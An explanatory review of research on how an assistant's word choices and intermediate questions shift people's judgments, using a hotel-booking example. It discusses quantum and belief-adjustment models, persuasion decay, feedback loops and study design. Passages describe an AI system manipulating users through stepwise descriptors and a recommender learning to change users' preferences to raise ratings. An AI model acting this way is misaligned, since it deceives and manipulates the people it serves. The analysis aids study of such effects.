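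The same misunderstanding could occur in a chat. If an assistant asks what the traveller thinks of the hotel, mentions the bars, and asks again, she may assume the second question is about the bars. The difference between her answers would then overstate how much her view of the hotel had changed.

Judgments can also affect memory. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Arkes and Harkness in which making a diagnosis influenced clinicians' memory of a patient's symptoms and could lead them to forget ones that did not fit. By analogy, a traveller who has agreed that the street sounds lively might later forget the guest who couldn't sleep.

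### How an early leaning colours later facts

People tend to form a leaning before they have all the facts and then interpret the remaining facts in its favour, which researchers call *predecisional distortion*. It had mostly been studied in choices between two options, such as two restaurants. In *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) tested whether it also occurs when people evaluate only one.

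In the first experiment, 118 students imagined spending a $150 gift on a handheld organiser and read about six of its attributes, one per page. One attribute was good news (a generous set of functions), one was bad news (a price of about $199), and the other four were neutral. Either the good or the bad news came first, and the other came fifth. After each page, students rated on a nine-point scale how appealing that information made the organiser.

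Students who read the good news first rated the neutral attributes 6.06 on average, compared with 4.86 among those who read the bad news first. Students rated the price 4.06 when it came first and 5.02 when it came fifth, so it hardly seemed like a drawback when it came later. Of those who started with the good news, 48% said they would buy the organiser, compared with 22% of those who started with the bad news.

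This kind of distortion also affected judgments of plain numbers. In another experiment, 102 business students considered a lottery with a 2.5% chance of winning $200. Those who learned the prize first rated its value at 5.14 out of 9, while those who learned the odds first rated it at 4.19. The students who already knew the prize also rated the odds as better (2.54 compared with 1.96).

These ratings might have strengthened the leaning by making students commit to it. Bond and colleagues therefore repeated the lottery experiment with 51 other students, without asking for ratings along the way. At the end, they asked how many columns of figures the students would add up to get a ticket. Those who read about the prize first offered 45.5 columns on average, and those who read about the odds first offered 26.2. So order mattered even without the earlier ratings. The experiment didn't directly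 compare the two procedures, so it doesn't show whether asking for ratings makes the effect larger.

Being careful may not help much. Bond and colleagues cite studies of choices between two options in which neither expertise nor an instruction to reserve judgment eliminated the distortion.

### When the next judgment moves closer and when it moves away

Distortion and the evaluation bias work in opposite directions. A good first impression improves the ratings of later attributes, but rating a good advertisement worsens the rating of a bad one. The *inclusion/exclusion model*, a theory by the psychologists Schwarz and Bless that White and colleagues discuss, offers one way to reconcile them. In this model, people's judgments move towards earlier information when they include it in their picture of the thing they are judging, and away from it when they use it as a standard of comparison.

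On this view, a traveller who has said the busy hotel sounds lively may think better of its small rooms, because they belong to the same hotel. If the assistant then shows her a drab hotel by the ring road, she may rate it lower than she would have without the question. An assistant designed to sell her the first hotel would benefit from both effects.

The clinical study doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because both parts of a summary described the same patient, yet the second judgment moved away from the first. Bond and colleagues suggest that distortion may be weaker when new information contradicts earlier information about the same attribute, as a report of good health contradicts a list of symptoms. A guest's complaint that the "lively" street was unbearable might also weaken distortion.

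### A model borrowed from quantum mechanics

White and colleagues predicted the evaluation bias from *quantum probability*, a set of rules for calculating probabilities that physicists developed for particles. Some psychologists find the rules useful because measuring a particle can change its state, and asking people for a judgment may change their state of mind in a similar way. These psychologists make no claim about physics in the brain.

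In the simplest version, the traveller's state of mind is an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper. One direction on the paper stands for the judgment "appealing" and the direction at right angles to it for "unappealing". If her arrow makes an angle θ with "appealing", the probability that she will call the hotel appealing is

P(appealing) = cos² θ

This is 1 at 0°, 0.5 at 45° and 0 at 90°. New information turns the arrow by some angle, and answering a question makes it jump to the direction of her answer. If she says "appealing" at 45°, her arrow moves to "appealing", and she would give the same answer if the assistant immediately asked again.

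The jump can produce the evaluation bias. Suppose a good advertisement leaves a person's arrow 20° from "positive", and a bad advertisement then turns it by 60°, through "positive" and towards "negative". If she only looked at the good one, her arrow ends up 40° from "positive", and her chance of judging the bad one positively is cos² 40°, or 0.59. If she rated the good one as positive, her arrow first jumps to "positive", so the same turn leaves it 60° away and the chance drops to 0.25.

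The prediction depends on which way the arrow turns as well as on the jump. If the arrow turned the other way, then without the first rating it would end up 80° from "positive", and the chance of a positive rating would be only 0.03. Rating the good advertisement would then make people rate the bad one more favorably. White and colleagues assume that the arrow turns through the answer the person was already more likely to give, which produces the bias they found.

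### From "unappealing" to "appealing" in small steps

The jump affects the answers to later questions. Suppose the traveller has just said that the hotel sounds unappealing, so her arrow is now at 90° to "appealing". If the assistant then asks whether the hotel sounds appealing, the probability that she agrees is cos² 90°, which is 0.

Now suppose the assistant first asks whether the hotel sounds sociable (30° from "unappealing"), then lively (60°), and then appealing (90°). Each time she agrees, her arrow moves to the new word, so the next word is only 30° away. She agrees to each with probability cos² 30°, or 0.75, and to all three with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42.

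| Questions | Angle of each step | Chance of agreeing to each | Chance of agreeing to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30° | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 10° | 0.97 | 0.76 |

With 90 steps of 1°, the chance that a person agrees to all of them is about 0.97, so an assistant that chose its descriptors carefully enough could in theory lead almost anyone from one judgment to its opposite.

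In ordinary probability, a question only reveals an opinion that the person already holds. The *law of total probability* then applies:

P(appealing) = P(lively) × P(appealing if lively) + P(not lively) × P(appealing if not lively)

If there is no chance that she finds the hotel appealing, this sum is 0, and asking about "lively" first can't change it. The quantum model breaks this law because giving the first answer changes her state of mind.

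The figures in the table are calculated from the model, not measured in an experiment. Nobody has measured the angle between "lively" and "appealing", and none of the experiments by White, Bond, Wojciechowski and their colleagues used descriptors chosen by an AI system. The simple model also implies something hard to believe, which is that rejecting a descriptor can make a sceptical traveller more likely to find a hotel appealing. With two steps of 45°, a traveller who says the hotel doesn't sound lively ends up 45° from "appealing" on the other side, so she is just as likely to call it appealing as someone who accepted the descriptor.

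### The belief-adjustment model

A judgment can change later ones without any quantum rules. In 1992, Hogarth and Einhorn proposed the *belief-adjustment model*, in which people revise an opinion a little with each new piece of information:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ₋₁ and Sₖ are a person's opinions before and after the kth piece of information, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of the new information is s(xₖ), R is the reference point the person compares it with, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. White and colleagues use the previous opinion, Sₖ₋₁, as R. They set wₖ to 1 − Sₖ₋₁ when the new information is better than expected and to Sₖ₋₁ when it is worse, so a disappointment gets more weight the more the person already likes the thing.

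In the model, a person's final judgment depends on whether she judges after each item or only at the end. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and sees a good item worth 0.9, then a bad one worth 0.1. If she judges each in turn, she goes up to 0.70 and then down to 0.70 + 0.70 × (0.1 − 0.70), or 0.28. If she judges only at the end, White and colleagues assume only the last item counts, and she goes to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5), or 0.30. The extra judgment makes the final one slightly harsher, as in the evaluation bias.

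With milder items, worth 0.8 and 0.2, the same formulas give 0.36 step by step and 0.35 at the end, a tiny effect in the opposite direction. The model can therefore produce the evaluation bias but doesn't firmly predict it. Hogarth and Einhorn also designed the model for pieces of evidence about a single conclusion, so White and colleagues had to extend it to separate items.

White and colleagues compared the two models by fitting each one to two of each manager's ratings and using it to predict the third, the strategy rating that followed a rating of the organisation. Wojciechowski and colleagues did much the same with average ratings for each patient. They also tested a version of the quantum model with noise, in which the arrow sometimes jumps to the opposite of the answer given. The scores below measure how badly each model fits, with a penalty for any extra parameters, so lower is better.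 Only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Judgments | Quantum | Quantum with noise | Belief adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, positive then negative | 85 | – | 66 |
| Managers, negative then positive | 129 | – | 135 |
| Clinicians, disorder then health | −16.6 | −13.2 | −14.0 |
| Clinicians, health then disorder | −19.8 | −28.3 | −22.6 |

Neither model does better overall. About half of the managers gave both questions the same rating, and White and colleagues assigned these managers to the first two rows at random. With them excluded, the belief-adjustment model still did better in the first row (52 compared with 64), and the quantum model did better in the second by a wider margin (104 compared with 122).

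The clinical comparison rests on only 12 average ratings. The noisy quantum model did best for patients whose healthy part came first, but the experiment had found no reliable bias in that order. In the other order, where the bias was strong, all three models predicted too small an effect. The noisy version also needed a noise level of 0.49 there, which means that the arrow jumped to the wrong answer almost half the time. That much noise largely removes the model's assumption that an answer fixes a person's state of mind.

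Both models fitted the managers' ratings much better than they fitted ratings that White and colleagues had partly replaced with random numbers. This test is easy to pass, because people who like their company's strategy at one point in a survey usually still like it 88 questions later. A harder test would be whether either model predicts ratings better than assuming that people give the same rating twice.

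### Objections to quantum models

A common worry is that quantum models are flexible enough to fit anything. Wojciechowski and colleagues accept that researchers could adapt the general framework to any result, but say the same is true of ordinary probability theory. They think each model's assumptions should decide whether it is convincing. White and colleagues add that the quantum model specifies exactly where the state of mind goes after an answer, whereas ordinary probability allows an effect in either direction. This is a fair reply, although the assumption about the direction of the turn weakens it.

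The model also treats every judgment as a choice between two answers. Someone who gives the organisation 4 out of 7 has expressed almost no preference, yet her arrow must jump all the way to "positive" or "negative". White and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the predicted effect too large when the first judgment is ambiguous. They also note that strong information can turn the arrow past the answer it supports. They propose more elaborate versions with finer scales, imperfect jumps and turns that settle in the right place. These might fit better but would be harder to refute.

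Defenders of quantum probability sometimes argue that following its rules is rational. Wojciechowski and colleagues limit this claim to cases where asking a question changes what is being asked about. For example, asking a teenager how his exam revision is going may make him anxious and so change his plans for Friday night. A clinician's provisional judgment doesn't change whether the patient is ill, so letting it influence the final diagnosis would be a mistake.

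The hotel example includes both kinds of question. Asking the traveller whether the street sounds loud can't change how noisy it is, and her estimate of the noise shouldn't depend on the question. But she may have had no settled preference about lively streets until the assistant asked whether she would enjoy one.

### Agreeing with an AI system's advice

*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024) reports an online experiment with 192 people that tested whether judging an AI system's advice changes how much people trust it. According to the preprint, participants acted as image analysts and looked at 21 pictures that an AI system had supposedly labelled. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI's advice on each picture, while the other only acknowledged it. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to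 delegate the decision to the AI in future.

People who had agreed or disagreed were consistently more willing to delegate. The AI's accuracy did not justify this, since the researchers had made up its advice so that it was right 48% of the time, although participants did not know the figure.

Humr and Canan also tested the law of total probability. They counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate and found that the chance of delegating differed between the groups, which it shouldn't if a question only reveals what people already think. They chose the cut-off themselves, but report that lower cut-offs produced larger violations.

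Humr and Canan take this as a reason to use quantum models. The violation suggests that asking made a difference, but it doesn't show why. Having to agree or disagree may have made people look at the picture more closely, or feel committed to advice they had endorsed. An ordinary probability model can also fit the results if it lets the question change how people get from advice to delegation. Humr and Canan point out that such a model would fit any result and so couldn't be tested. That is a reason to prefer a stricter theory, but it isn't evidence that the quantum one is true.

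A later study doesn't settle the matter either. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 34 people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, then saw the verdict of a simulated AI that agreed with them about 75% of the time. After every 28 faces, they rated the AI's reliability. A quantum model in which each rating resets the person's state of mind fit the changes in their ratings reasonably well. But everyone gave ratings, so there was no comparison group to show how trust would have developed without them, and the researchers themselves call the reset debatable.

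The experiment by Humr and Canan is the closest of these to an assistant that asks "does it sound lively?", but it measured trust in the adviser, not opinions of what the advice was about. If its result carries over to travel, asking a traveller after each hotel whether she agrees with the assistant's description might make her more willing to let the assistant book the next one, even if its descriptions are no more accurate than chance. The experiment's question was also more balanced than the assistant's because it offered both "agree" and "disagree", whereas "Does it sound lively?" offers only one word for the street, so a traveller who finds it noisy has to come up with that word herself.

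## How wording effects build up over weeks of use

A traveller who plans every trip with the same assistant reads dozens of its descriptions. If the assistant has a slant, most of its wording shifts the traveller's judgments in the same direction. The total shift depends on how much *carry-over* there is from one description to the next. Carry-over is the part of a wording effect that remains in later judgments after the wording is gone.

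### A model of repeated descriptions

Suppose the traveller often visits the city for work and rates the hotel on the busy street from 0 to 10. The assistant describes the hotel to her before each trip. A simple model of her rating is

e(t+1) = e(t) + a × (b − e(t)) + k × d(t)

Here e(t) is her evaluation after t descriptions, and b is the evaluation her own experience supports. The return rate a is the share of the gap between them that closes from one description to the next. The valence d(t) is 1 for "lively", −1 for "noisy" and 0 for a neutral word, and k is the size of the push from one description.

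If k is 0.2, a is 0.1 and the assistant always writes "lively", the first description raises her rating to 0.2 points above b. A tenth of that shift wears off before the second description adds another 0.2, which brings the shift to 0.38 points. After five descriptions it is 0.82 points. It levels off at 2 points, where the amount that wears off between descriptions (0.1 × 2) equals the amount each one adds. The limit is k / a when the wording stays the same, so with a return rate of 0.5 it would be 0.4 points.

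Her experience may not stay fixed, though. Bond and colleagues found that people interpret later facts in ways that favour their early leaning, so a traveller who expects a lively street may remember the noise outside her window as atmosphere. To model this, let b move a fraction c of the way towards her current evaluation after each description. The last column of the table uses c = 0.05.

| Points above her starting rating | a = 0.1, b fixed | a = 0.5, b fixed | a = 0.1, b moves |
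|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 description | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After 5 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| After 10 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| After 20 | 1.76 | 0.40 | 2.19 |
| If the descriptions never stop | 2.00 | 0.40 | No limit but the scale |
| Long after they stop at 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

With a return rate of 0.1, her rating over the first five descriptions is almost the same whether or not b moves, so a short experiment could not detect the movement. Once the assistant stops writing "lively", her rating drifts back to where it began if b is fixed, but stays 1.33 points higher for good if b has moved. The model is the same for a traveller who misremembers her nights at the hotel and one who has learned to enjoy busy streets.

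These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The model also assumes that the twentieth "lively" has as much effect as the first, which is unlikely, since by then she knows what the assistant will write. In the model, the effects build up only if the wording leans one way overall. When "lively" and "noisy" alternate, their effects nearly cancel.

### How fast the effect of one conversation fades

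The return rate has more evidence than any other part of the model, but that evidence is limited and comes from studies of persuasion about politics and morals, not descriptions of hotels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that nearly all experiments measured opinions right after the conversation and few followed up later.

Follow-up studies disagree about how quickly the effects fade. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or, as a control, about cats and dogs. The chat about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but a week later only a small part of the effect remained, mainly among the most extreme partisans.

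In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political statement with GPT-4o. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their agreement remained.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the effect did not fade. About 50 people talked to two chatbots, one that tried to shift their moral judgments and one that was neutral. On an index of movement in the intended direction, the gap between the two was 0.11 immediately afterwards and 0.13 after two weeks. This is weak evidence that the effect lasts, because the sample was small and the later difference only just reached significance, after the researchers had removed two outliers.

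The longest follow-up, and by far the largest, comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems and human persuaders argued for policies in text chats lasting about 15 minutes. In September 2026, 2,782 participants re-rated their agreement, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

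Effects on behaviour may fade more completely. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked to an AI system gave away 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group. When they got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect.

If 40% of an effect remains after 30 days and it fades at a constant rate, it loses roughly 3% a day. In the model, someone who reads a slanted description every day would then have a return rate of 0.03, and the shift would level off at 33 times the effect of a single description. The ceiling would be about five times that effect for a weekly user and less than twice for a monthly user. The figure of 33 is hard to believe, because it assumes every description has an equally strong effect. But the comparison suggests that how often people use an assistant matters at least as much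 as how strongly it words any one description. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise think real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

However, a constant rate of decay doesn't fit the longer follow-up. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found around 14%. The two experiments used different AI models and arguments, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, the pattern looks more like a quick initial drop after which the rest of the effect lasts, as in the version of the model where b moves. The same pattern would appear if a few people changed their minds permanently and everyone else forgot the conversation.

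There are two reasons to expect a descriptor's effect to fade faster than this. First, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended heavily on how many factual claims a persuader made, whereas emphatic wording didn't explain the AI systems' advantage. A reader can remember a fact about immigration and use it months later, but "lively" gives her much less to remember. Second, travellers later stay at the hotels, and a bad night is a stronger correction than most people ever get to their views on policy.

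### Learning a bias through repetition

Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied the effects of repeated interaction with AI, which follow-ups of a single conversation don't show. They ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it labeled new faces "more sad" 65.3% of the time.

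New participants did 150 trials alone, then 300 with the network. In each trial with the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. The important measure is their first answer, because any bias in it must have come from earlier trials. Three other groups did the same task with a different partner or a false label, with 50 people in each group.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
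|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI system's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The network's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people's | An AI system's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Other people's | Other people's | 51.5% on average | No significant rise |

People gradually picked up the network's bias and applied it to faces they had not yet received advice on. The stronger bias in the network's answers and people's belief that the answers came from an AI system both contributed. People also changed their answers more often when they thought an AI system disagreed with them, 33% of the time with the network compared with 11% with other people.

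Glickman and Sharot found the same kind of growth in a task about moving dots. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 points on average. In a version with 50 people and five blocks of trials, participants' own estimates became 5 points too high on average, and the error rose by about a point per block. An accurate algorithm made people steadily more accurate. In the main version, people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

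In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed participants pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which were of white men. Afterwards, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was a financial manager. People who saw abstract fractals instead showed no such change. Seeing these pictures is closer to reading descriptions than receiving advice is, because the pictures portrayed managers without recommending an answer.

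These experiments support the idea that small pushes add up, but they suggest a different ceiling from the model's. Participants' answers approached the network's 65% and ended just below it. If people were learning how the network tends to answer, their answers would stop changing once they matched the network's. Similarly, a traveller's rating might stop rising once it matched the impression the assistant's descriptions gave, even where k / a is higher.

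The tasks also differ greatly from weeks of travel planning. Participants made a few hundred quick judgments that had correct answers, but trials ended by showing them the AI's answer instead of the correct one. A traveller eventually finds out what the street is like at night, which would slow or reverse the build-up.

### Words that users take over

A user may also adopt the assistant's vocabulary. The wording effect would then extend beyond the chat, because she would use the same descriptors when thinking about hotels or recommending one to a friend.

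Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for ChatGPT's influence on speech in 824,634 podcast episodes, screened to exclude scripted speech. They measured which words ChatGPT favoured by having it edit human-written texts. They then compared each word's use with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

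Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than its synthetic control. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 became less common, although the change was clear for only 15 of them. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common, but "delve" had fallen 15% below its control by the last six months of the data, which run to April 2026. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began avoiding the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and later models also used it less.

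*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in most AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but no significant rise in "delve". It treats the link to AI as a plausible conjecture. Some of these words may already have been growing more popular, in which case language models would have sped up the change rather than started it.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues strengthens the causal claim. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that randomly used one of two synonyms for things in the pictures, such as "mug" or "cup". During the game, people used a word in 61% of cases if the chatbot had used it and 17% if it had used the synonym. When they described new pictures without the chatbot, after three minutes of arithmetic and pattern matching, the figures were still 58% and 23%. The effect carried over for adjectives as well as for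 nouns and verbs. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

This shows that people can carry over vocabulary without noticing, but it covers minutes rather than weeks and doesn't show that their evaluations change. Switching from "cup" to "mug" doesn't mean someone thinks better of the object, but a person who switches from "noisy" to "lively" probably does think better of the street, or soon will. Nobody has tested whether adopting an evaluative descriptor from an assistant changes later ratings. If it does, the assistant could reinforce the effect. Zhang and colleagues found that models' advice varies with the wording of the question, so a traveller who picked up the word "lively" from the assistant and asks for "somewhere lively" may get a warmer recommendation of the same hotel.

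### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on writing assistants come closer to showing that wording affects opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions expressed in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

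In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The attitudes of people who received biased autocomplete suggestions while writing about social issues moved toward the assistant's position in a later survey.

One explanation is that AI suggestions change where writers' ideas come from. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI suggestions shift from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on those suggestions. This fits query theory, in which the thoughts that come first crowd out later ones. A guest whose phone suggests "lively" as she starts a review will probably think first of the music and the crowd, and may never consider how late the music went on.

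In all these experiments, participants took the attitude survey after the writing task, so the results are evidence that effects on writing carry over to judgment, but not that they build up over weeks. The suggestions also contained arguments and whole opinions, not only descriptors.

### Ratings that feed the next system

What one user reads can also affect other users through the data the first user provides. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) showed people a recommender's predicted rating as they gave their own. People tended to rate towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. Their ratings were then less useful for advising others because they partly repeated the system's own predictions.

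*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar effect in three laboratory experiments, where the rating that a system displayed acted as an anchor for people's own. This happened even in the two experiments where viewers rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The effect was linear, so doubling the error in the displayed rating doubled the shift. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

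The loop is easy to calculate if the effect is linear. Suppose guests who saw no prediction would rate the hotel 6, and guests who see one move 30% of the way towards it. If the website displays 7 by mistake, they rate the hotel 6.3. A system that learns only from these new ratings then displays 6.3, the next guests give 6.09, and the error soon shrinks to almost nothing.

A constant slant causes a lasting error. If every new version of the system adds half a point and guests move 30% of the way towards the displayed rating, that rating settles about 0.7 points too high (0.5 / (1 − 0.3)). If guests moved 80% of the way, the error would settle at 2.5 points. Cosley and colleagues report that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, which is one reason to expect a smaller error. Users who noticed would presumably trust the system less, so its ratings would influence theirs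 less.

The error could also grow from one version to the next if the system amplifies the bias in its data. Glickman and Sharot's network turned a 3-point bias in human answers into a 15-point one. To find out why, they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time. When the labels were accurate apart from a similar 3% bias, it did not amplify the bias.

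When the data contain no other useful pattern, the best guess is always the more common answer. If 53% of guests call a street lively and 47% call it noisy, and nothing in the listing predicts who will say which, a system that picks the likeliest word will write "lively" every time. A language model that chooses its words partly by chance could stay closer to the guests' 53%. If a system amplified an error fivefold and guests moved only 30% of the way toward its description, the error would still grow by half each round (5 × 0.3 = 1.5) until it reached the end of the scale.

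Descriptors can go through the same loop in written reviews. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier research in which people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text leaned positive, and more negative ones when it leaned negative. A company whose keyboard or app helps guests write reviews, and whose assistant then summarises them, would partly be summarising its own suggestions. Checking the summary against the reviews would not reveal this, because both would have the same slant.

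### Why changing the rater can pay

So far the loop has needed no one to want it. But a system that a company optimises for high ratings over a long period has a direct incentive to change the people who give them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe this incentive formally. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as another list, xₜ. The value the user gets from the item is the product of the two:

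value = uₜ · xₜ

A recommender can raise this value by finding a better item or by moving the user's preferences towards items it can easily supply. Both count as success on the usual measures of engagement.

Suppose the traveller likes quiet hotels, but the city has few of them, and she rates the ones the assistant finds her at 6. The city also has plenty of excellent hotels on busy streets. If the assistant keeps recommending those in warm language, she rates the first three at 4, but by then her taste has changed and she rates the rest at 8. Serving her original taste gives a higher total over five trips (30 points compared with 28), but changing her taste gives a higher total over ten (68 compared with 60). A system trained to maximise the total over ten trips could learn to change her taste by trial and error, even though nobody had told it to influence her.

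A system that maximises only the next rating has no incentive to change her taste, since doing so lowers her ratings at first. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that even short-sighted systems can shift preferences as a side effect. In their simulation, a system trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree.

To judge such shifts, they compare the value users get from the chosen items under their changed preferences with the value they would have got under "safe" preferences. In the example, the traveller rates the later hotels at 8 but would have rated them at 4 with her original taste. The 4-point difference per trip comes from the assistant changing her taste. On a measure that penalises such differences, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system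 trained to avoid them.

It is hard to decide which preferences count as safe. Using a traveller's original tastes as the standard would penalise any change, including her discovery that she enjoys live music. Carroll and colleagues also propose using the way her preferences would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which they call the natural shift. This roughly approximates having no recommender, and they accept that their method will flag some harmless changes.

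The users in these results are simulated, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far harmful shifts of this kind occur in practice. Their recommender also influences people only by choosing items. An assistant that writes its own descriptions can also change tastes through wording, even when it recommends the same hotels in the same order, and this makes the shift harder to find in records of its recommendations.

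### Ratings that rise without an AI system

Ratings can rise because people have had practice at rating, so if a company finds that its users rate hotels higher after two months with the assistant, neither the wording nor better recommendations may be the cause. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports that judges on a television dance competition gave higher scores over 20 seasons, and that university professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course repeatedly. Improvement in the dancers and students could explain those results, but not the same rise over two weeks in an experiment that presented short stories in random order. The proposed explanation is that judging becomes easier with practice, and people take the ease as a sign that what they are judging is good.

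Practice can also change judgments without AI. Glickman and Sharot's participants largely lost their tendency to see faces as sad after the first block of trials, before they had interacted with any AI system.

A study of how wording effects build up needs a control group that rates the same hotels just as often but reads even-handed descriptions. If ratings rose by 0.5 points among people who read slanted descriptions and by 0.4 in the control group, the slant would account for only 0.1 points. A before-and-after comparison without the control group would attribute all 0.5 points to the slant.

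Nobody seems to have followed how individual people's opinions change over weeks of reading descriptors written by an AI system. The sponsored-book experiments lasted one session each, and the long dining-hall trial of vegetable labels did not track changes in individual diners' opinions. The persuasion studies returned to the same people weeks or months later, but after conversations full of arguments. The podcast research tracks the vocabulary of speakers in general, without showing who had used ChatGPT.

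The push, the return rate and any movement in b are therefore unknown for a word such as "lively". Measuring them would require a study that varies only the adjectives for several weeks, then keeps collecting ratings after the slanted wording stops. Without those later ratings, a traveller whose opinion is about to drift back would look much the same as one whose opinion has changed permanently.

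## How wording effects are measured

A study that varies only the adjectives is harder to build than it sounds. It should estimate the difference in evaluation that the wording alone causes, while the facts, the options on offer, their order and the length of the text stay the same. For the hotel on the busy street, each traveller has two possible ratings:

effect on traveller i = Rᵢ(after "lively") − Rᵢ(after "noisy")

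Nobody can observe how the same traveller would respond to each description without having seen the other, because a traveller who has read one can't go back to not having read it. Researchers therefore estimate the average effect over many people.

Descriptions used to measure a wording effect should state the same facts. If one group reads "a lively hotel two minutes from the main square" and another reads "a noisy hotel above bars that stay open until 2 a.m.", the first group will probably give higher ratings, but the difference will not measure wording alone, because the groups also learned different facts about the location. A better pair is "the street is lively at night, and its bars stay open until 2 a.m." and the same sentence with "noisy" in place of "lively". Readers may still infer different facts from the two words, such as what kind of sound to expect. No design can remove this,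 because such inferences are part of how evaluative descriptors work.

### Length, order and the choice of examples

An experiment on AI shoppers shows how easily the effects of a text's other features can be mistaken for an effect of its wording. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had language models recommend one of two products with the same price, star rating and specifications. One product's description ended with an extra sentence. The researchers raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time, and used the price increase to measure the sentence's influence. The experiment tested only models, but the same precautions apply to studies of people.

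At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose a product whose description ended "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing" over one with no extra sentence. The sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 12.9% higher price when the competing product had no extra sentence, and a 10.6% higher price when it had a dull sentence of the same length. Some of the best-seller sentence's apparent effect may therefore have come from making the description longer, though the two estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

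The order of the products also affected GPT-4o's choices. It chose the product shown first in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the extra sentence had little effect. To control for this, Buecheler and colleagues showed the product with the extra sentence first in exactly half of the trials.

A study also needs more than one example. The estimated effect of the best-seller sentence ranged from 10% to more than 26% across six pairs of headphones. A study of one hotel and one pair of adjectives could give a precise estimate that applies to very few other hotels.

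### Random assignment and repeated ratings

In the standard design, researchers assign people to wordings at random. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so if travellers who read "lively" rate a hotel 6.6 and those who read "noisy" rate the same hotel 5.8, the estimated effect is 0.8 points. This average doesn't show who was affected, because everyone might have moved by 0.8 points, or one person in ten by 8 points.

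Detecting small effects also requires large groups. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if each group contains about 16 / *d*² people. That is 64 people per group for a medium effect of 0.5, and 400 for a small effect of 0.2. The effect of swapping a single adjective could easily be small, so a study that finds no effect with 50 people per group is only weak evidence that there is none.

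Asking the same person for a rating before and after she reads a text is more efficient, because it removes stable differences between people, such as how generously they score. But the first rating can change the second, as the experiments on intermediate judgments suggest. People may also work out what the study is about. When Wang and colleagues piloted their experiment on Amazon's AI summaries, testers who saw the same combination of positive and negative texts for every product found the bias obvious and confusing. In the main study, each participant saw all four combinations.

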